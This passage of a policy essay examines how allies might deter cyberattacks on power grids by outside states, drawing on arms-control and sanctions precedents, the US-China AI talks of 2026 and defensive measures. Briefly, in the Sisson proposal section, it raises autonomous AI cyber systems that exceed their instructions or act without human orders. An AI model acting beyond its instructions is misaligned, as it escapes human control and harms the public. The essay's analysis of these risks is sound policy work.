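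The allies would also need something that outsiders cannot make themselves. Advanced AI chips seem to qualify, but they are becoming a weaker incentive. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of the H200 chips it may buy under licence because it was building up its own industry. He thought that industry was probably many years behind. If so, China was ready to accept worse chips to depend less on American ones.

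China's record inside the Montreal Protocol is more encouraging. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas had been rising for several years, and a year later they traced about half of the rise to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down and emissions fell. Anyone with the right instruments could measure the gas, and China lost little by stopping a few illegal foam factories. Outsiders can't measure hidden access to a power grid in the same way, and a state would lose more by giving it up.

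### Coalitions and blacklists

Some coalitions act without a treaty, relying on whichever states are willing. In December 2002 Spanish forces boarded the *So San*, a ship carrying North Korean missiles beneath a load of cement, and then had to let it sail on to Yemen because they had no legal ground to keep the cargo. The following May, President George W. Bush launched the Proliferation Security Initiative. It has no treaty or headquarters, but more than 100 governments have since promised to use their existing laws to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction and the parts for them. The United States also signed boarding agreements with eleven states, including Panama and Liberia, where many of the world's ships are registered. If Liberia does not answer an American boarding request within two hours, the United States may board the ship.

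In October 2003 Germany and Italy diverted the *BBC China*, which was taking uranium centrifuge parts to Libya, and Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme two months later. The Proliferation Security Initiative did not stop North Korea from building a bomb, and how much credit it deserves in the Libyan case is disputable, because Libya was already negotiating and intelligence services had been following the supply network for years.

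The Liberian agreement may be a more useful model for the allies than the initiative. Attackers often work through servers in other countries, as they did in Poland. The allies could persuade countries that host many servers to agree in advance that hosting companies will preserve the records of any machine taking part in an attack and disconnect it, unless the host country objects within two hours. Such agreements would inconvenience Russian units and North Korean hackers, many of whom work from abroad. They would not cover servers in China, which has never endorsed the shipping initiative.

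The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, has had more effect on outsiders. It publishes standards, sends teams to check whether countries meet them, and lists those that fall short. In 2000 it listed 15 places, including Russia. Russia passed a money-laundering law in 2001, came off the list in 2002 and became a member in 2003. Listing hurts a country because banks everywhere respond on their own with more checks, higher charges or closed accounts. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, economists at the International Monetary Fund, estimated in 2021 that even the milder "grey list" reduces the money flowing into a country by 7.6% of GDP on average.

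A similar body could grade countries on how they treat hackers. It might ask whether their police preserve evidence on request, whether prosecutors charge people who attack foreign utilities, and whether hosting companies know who their customers are. Inspectors could answer these questions without attributing any particular attack, so the calculation would no longer depend on p. The threat of a poor grade would be serious for a country that shelters criminal gangs and still wants foreign investment.

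Inspections would not cover government hackers, because no inspector will get into a military unit. Politics would also limit the list. The Financial Action Task Force decides by consensus, so China, a member since 2007, could resist its own listing. The task force suspended Russia's membership in 2023, but through 2025 it had resisted Ukraine's repeated requests to list Russia.

A penalty that leaves a state with no legal way to earn money gives it more reason to hack. North Korea has been on the task force's blacklist for years. Shut out of ordinary banking, it turned to stealing money by computer. The UN's expert panel was investigating about $3 billion in cryptocurrency thefts that it suspected North Korea of committing between 2017 and 2023.

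### Living with holdouts

Sometimes an agreement has to succeed without the states that are hardest to persuade. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the following decade. Nine have them in 2026, partly because of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. Its members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections, so each can check that its neighbours are doing the same. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. North Korea joined in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in 2003.

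Some states joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty late. South Africa dismantled six bombs before joining in 1991, and China and France joined in 1992. China gave up little by joining, because the treaty recognises it as a nuclear power and lets it keep its weapons. A comparable offer on cyberattacks would recognise the right of the largest powers to keep their hidden access to other countries' grids, in exchange for a promise about when they would use it. A small state such as Kiribati would have little reason to sign such an agreement.

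India's case shows the risk of rewarding states that wait outside an agreement. After India's first nuclear test in 1974, countries that sell nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict exports. In 2008 the group exempted India at the urging of the United States, although India still had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An outside state may reasonably expect the members to give in first if it is large enough and useful enough to them against a rival.

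Partial membership is less of a problem for a blackout pledge than for a nuclear one. A country that gives up nuclear weapons while its neighbour builds them is in danger, but a country that promises not to black out cities loses little if its neighbour does not join, since it can still defend itself in other ways. A determined outsider does damage mainly by providing cover for members that want to cheat. North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests that the allies should include a clause on withdrawal. The treaty lets a member leave with three months' notice, even after years of receiving the training that comes with membership. A state that leaves the pledge should have to return what it gained and remain liable to the penalties for, say, two more years.

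### Bargains between rivals

Rivals can also bargain directly, without a wider agreement, if each wants something that only the other can give. North Korea did this in 1994, when it agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The freeze lasted eight years, a fairly good result with such an isolated government, until the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. Persuading North Korea to give up hacking would be harder because hacking earns it so much money. But that money comes from theft, and North Korea gains little from causing blackouts abroad in peacetime, so it might ask for little in return for agreeing not to attack power and water systems.

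The United States and Russia already have a communication link for cyber incidents. In June 2013 Presidents Obama and Putin agreed to exchange warnings through the centres their governments had built to prevent nuclear war. On 31 October 2016, according to press reports, the Obama administration used the link to warn Russia against interfering in the presidential election eight days later. Russian hackers had already leaked the Democrats' emails by then. American officials found no tampering with the vote count, though Russia may never have planned any.

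A new agreement with Russia would compete with larger issues. Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026) reports that the three presidents discussed nuclear arms and the war in Ukraine when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. While the war goes on, Russia is unlikely to promise to spare power grids, since Ukraine's grid is one of its main targets.

### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

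The talks between Washington and Beijing started from a shared worry about people outside both governments. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Bessent said that the two governments were discussing AI "guardrails", according to The Star's *Bessent to CNBC* (2026). Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* reported that he wanted a protocol to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors". An agreement about terrorists and criminals is easier to reach than one about the two governments' own hackers, but Chinese companies complicate it by publishing strong models that anyone can download.

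By September, American and Chinese officials had held a first round of talks on AI even while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). American officials proposed a channel for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Trump and Xi met at the White House that month but reached no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). Each government then published its own account, and the two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November.

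| Date | Commitment | Where it appears | Would it cover a blackout? |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons | White House account of Xi's meeting with Biden | No |
| September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for incidents | White House account | Perhaps, as an incident to report |
| September 2026 | The two countries can continue their dialogue, and AI must stay under human control | Chinese account | Only in the most general sense |
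| November 2026 | The two should coordinate on AI safety and keep AI under human control | Chinese account of Xi's remarks | Only in the most general sense |
| November 2026 | No major military operation without a human involved | A television interview with Bessent | Unclear |

The strongest promise on military AI is therefore also the least documented. Bessent announced it on CNBC on 20 November, the day after the presidents met. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions AI safety and human control but not military decisions, cyberattacks or infrastructure. Voice of America reported that the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks, and Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) pointed out that neither side had explained how it would work.

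The wording is open to wide interpretation. Bessent spoke of humans taking part in "any" military decision an AI makes, then of AI not acting alone in "major" ones. Ten officers who switch off a foreign city's power from an office might not consider this a major military operation. A government could even claim human involvement when an operator puts in a few minutes for hours of AI work, as happened in the 2025 espionage campaign.

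The presidents also disagree about written rules. On the day they met, Trump said he opposed global regulation of AI while Xi asked for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). They may soon have another chance to put an agreement in writing, since AsiaOne reported that they planned to meet in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

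Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that the September arrangements should not be judged as arms control. They limit neither country's AI and include no enforcement or verification. She compares them with the voluntary steps the United States and the Soviet Union took to make accidents and misunderstandings less dangerous, and by that standard they are worth having. The 2024 promise on nuclear weapons had a similarly modest purpose. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that neither country had been about to hand its weapons to AI, according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024).

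### Sisson and Jiang's proposals

More specific proposals came from outside government. In September, the Brookings Institution in Washington published *Advancing human control of military AI*, which presents an American view by Melanie Sisson of Brookings and a Chinese view by Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai. Both take part in a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held since 2019, and officials on both sides hear about its work. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* describes their proposals.

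Sisson proposes that only humans be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the victim would struggle to tell whether the attack had been ordered. Jiang would forbid AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He would also protect infrastructure such as energy, finance and health care. He wants both governments to define "meaningful human control" in the same way, so that the term allows the same degree of machine autonomy in both countries.

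A rule like Sisson's would not have prevented the winter blackout, which a government ordered. But once both countries had said publicly that only a person may start such an attack, a government whose software blacked out a city would have either ordered the attack or broken its promise. It could no longer expect sympathy for saying that the software acted alone, an excuse that is otherwise likely to become common.

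Jiang's other proposal, a military hotline for AI incidents, might let states use the same excuse again. He worries that one country's defensive AI will react to suspicious activity, and that the other country will mistake the reaction for an attack and retaliate. A government could call to explain that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. But a guilty government could say the same. In the first section's example, the expected penalty was 18 against a gain of 10. If the allies believed a false story about an accident half the time, the expected penalty would fall to 9, less than the gain from attacking.

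The allies could accept a government's claim that a blackout was an accident only if that government helped at once, for instance by handing over the software's instructions and the addresses of the machines running it, and by paying for the damage. This would discourage false claims, because a government that had ordered the blackout would have to end its own attack and expose its tools, while one that had caused it by accident would want the software stopped anyway.

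A hotline also works only if both governments answer it. China suspended military contacts with the United States in August 2022 and, according to the Pentagon, then "refused, cancelled, or ignored" a series of proposed talks. Carnegie Endowment (2023) describes a long pattern in which such contacts stop and start, and Beijing presents their return as a concession. A channel that closes whenever relations are bad will probably be closed during a crisis over Taiwan. Bureaucracy is another obstacle, because China handles AI through its arms-control officials, while in Washington the subject is spread over the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies, according to The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026).

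Neither proposal comes with a way to check compliance. Nobody outside a military unit can see whether an officer or an AI agent gave the final command. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes how the same problem shaped the nuclear test ban of 1963. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so a complete ban needed inspectors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year and the Americans asked for seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed covered every kind of test except those underground. Daley thinks the problem may be worse for limits on training advanced AI, the paper's subject, because each measure that reassures one side can also show it the other's secrets.

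A blackout is like a nuclear test in the open air, because everyone can see that it has happened, even if it takes months to establish who caused it. Hidden access to a power grid and autonomous agents in a laboratory are more like underground tests, which are harder to detect. The United States and China could promise not to disrupt each other's civilian power and water in peacetime, and each would notice a blackout. A promise to remove access like Volt Typhoon's would need inspections that neither would allow, because the inspectors would learn where the victim was weak and how the attacker had got in.

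### Defences that need nobody's consent

Deterrence by denial works the same way against signatories, outsiders and teenage hackers. A utility that replaces its default passwords doesn't need to know who would have used them. Investigators still have to learn how intruders got in, but they can work out who sent them later. Denial is therefore the only measure that addresses all the difficulties with outsiders at once. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that many security experts think established controls can handle most of the threat from AI agents.

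**Faster patching.** In a simplified example, attackers need 10 days after a fix appears to work out the flaw it repairs, and a utility needs 90 days to install the fix, so the utility is exposed for 80 days. If AI cuts the attackers' work to one day, the utility's exposure rises to 89 days, while that of a software firm that patches in 12 days rises from 2 days to 11. The increase is proportionally largest for the quickest defenders, but slow ones were already exposed for long periods. If the utility learned to patch in 15 days, it would be exposed for 14 days even against the faster attackers.

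A manual fallback can limit the damage from an attack by a state outside the agreement. After the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and the companies had people who knew how to use them. Many richer countries have automated that work and let the staff go.

Countries can practice restoring power after an attack. Restarting a dead grid is difficult because most power stations need electricity to start. In 2018 the research agency DARPA had crews on Plum Island, off New York, rebuild a grid from nothing while a team of hackers kept attacking it. In an exercise like that, crews can find a missing cable or an out-of-date phone list before a real outage. Drills don't solve the shortage of large transformers, which can take two years or more to arrive, so someone has to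 buy spares in advance.

**AI for defenders.** Anthropic offered more than 150 companies and the US government early use of its Mythos model so they could look for flaws before attackers did. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* recommends making early access standard and increasing government funding for it. It also warns that Anthropic kept most of the flaws private, so firms outside the programme may still be vulnerable to them.

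Companies can restrict access to their best hacking models, and governments can restrict chips. The US Commerce Department moved in November to limit China's use of advanced chips in data centres abroad, according to AsiaOne. These measures delay attackers, but perhaps for less time than their supporters hope. If the best open-weight models are six to seven months behind, an attacker who cannot use a restricted model in January can download something similar in July or August. A power company that installs fixes only at its October shutdown would then remain vulnerable for two or three months.

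All this costs money even in years without an attack. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and most serve a few thousand people and have no security staff. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cyber defences in their routine inspections of water systems. Three states sued, two industry associations joined them, and the agency withdrew the rule that October. Private companies own most American infrastructure and rarely have to cooperate with the government. CSIS notes that CISA, the federal agency meant to coordinate a response, has no clear power to direct other departments, and that budget cuts have led some information-sharing centres to charge for membership. CSIS wants a physical operations centre where officials could work together if the networks failed. The United States has over 7,000 power plants on three separate grids,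 and many other essential services fail without electricity.

Defenders' AI brings its own risks. An intruder can try to take over a system that has permission to change settings in a control network, and Jiang fears that automatic counterattacks will start a conflict that nobody chose. It is safer to let AI find flaws and isolate infected machines, and to leave any action that reaches into another country's network to people.

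Good defences can also weaken the threat of punishment. If the allies' hospitals have working generators and power returns on the first evening, nobody dies, and the attack may no longer count as an armed attack or meet the pledge's threshold. The attacker then risks less by trying, as the mild response to Iran's attack on Albania suggests. The EU's sanctions rules offer a remedy by covering failed attacks that could have had a significant effect. If the pledge likewise counted what the attacker tried to do, good defences would not reduce the penalty.

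Against China, denial may matter more than any penalty. If Beijing keeps its hidden access to slow American forces at the start of a war, a grid that recovers in hours makes that access much less valuable, whatever China thinks of the allies' resolve. North Korea, with smaller hacking forces and little to gain from a blackout, might give up sooner. Russia's attacks on Ukraine are less encouraging, because Russia turned to missiles after failing to cause a lasting blackout with cyberattacks.

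In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe another scheme that needs no treaty, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that tries to gain sole control of overwhelmingly powerful AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, so no state tries. The three think something like this already exists, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. The rivals would begin with spying and covert interference, and could go on to cyberattacks on cooling systems or nearby power plants, and finally to bombing. Like a pledge against blackouts, MAIM needs no signature from the state it deters, but it depends on keeping attacks on infrastructure available as a threat. A government that relied on it would have a reason to do what Volt Typhoon does, and the twelve allies would have to exempt sabotage of power plants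 that supply data centres from their own penalty.
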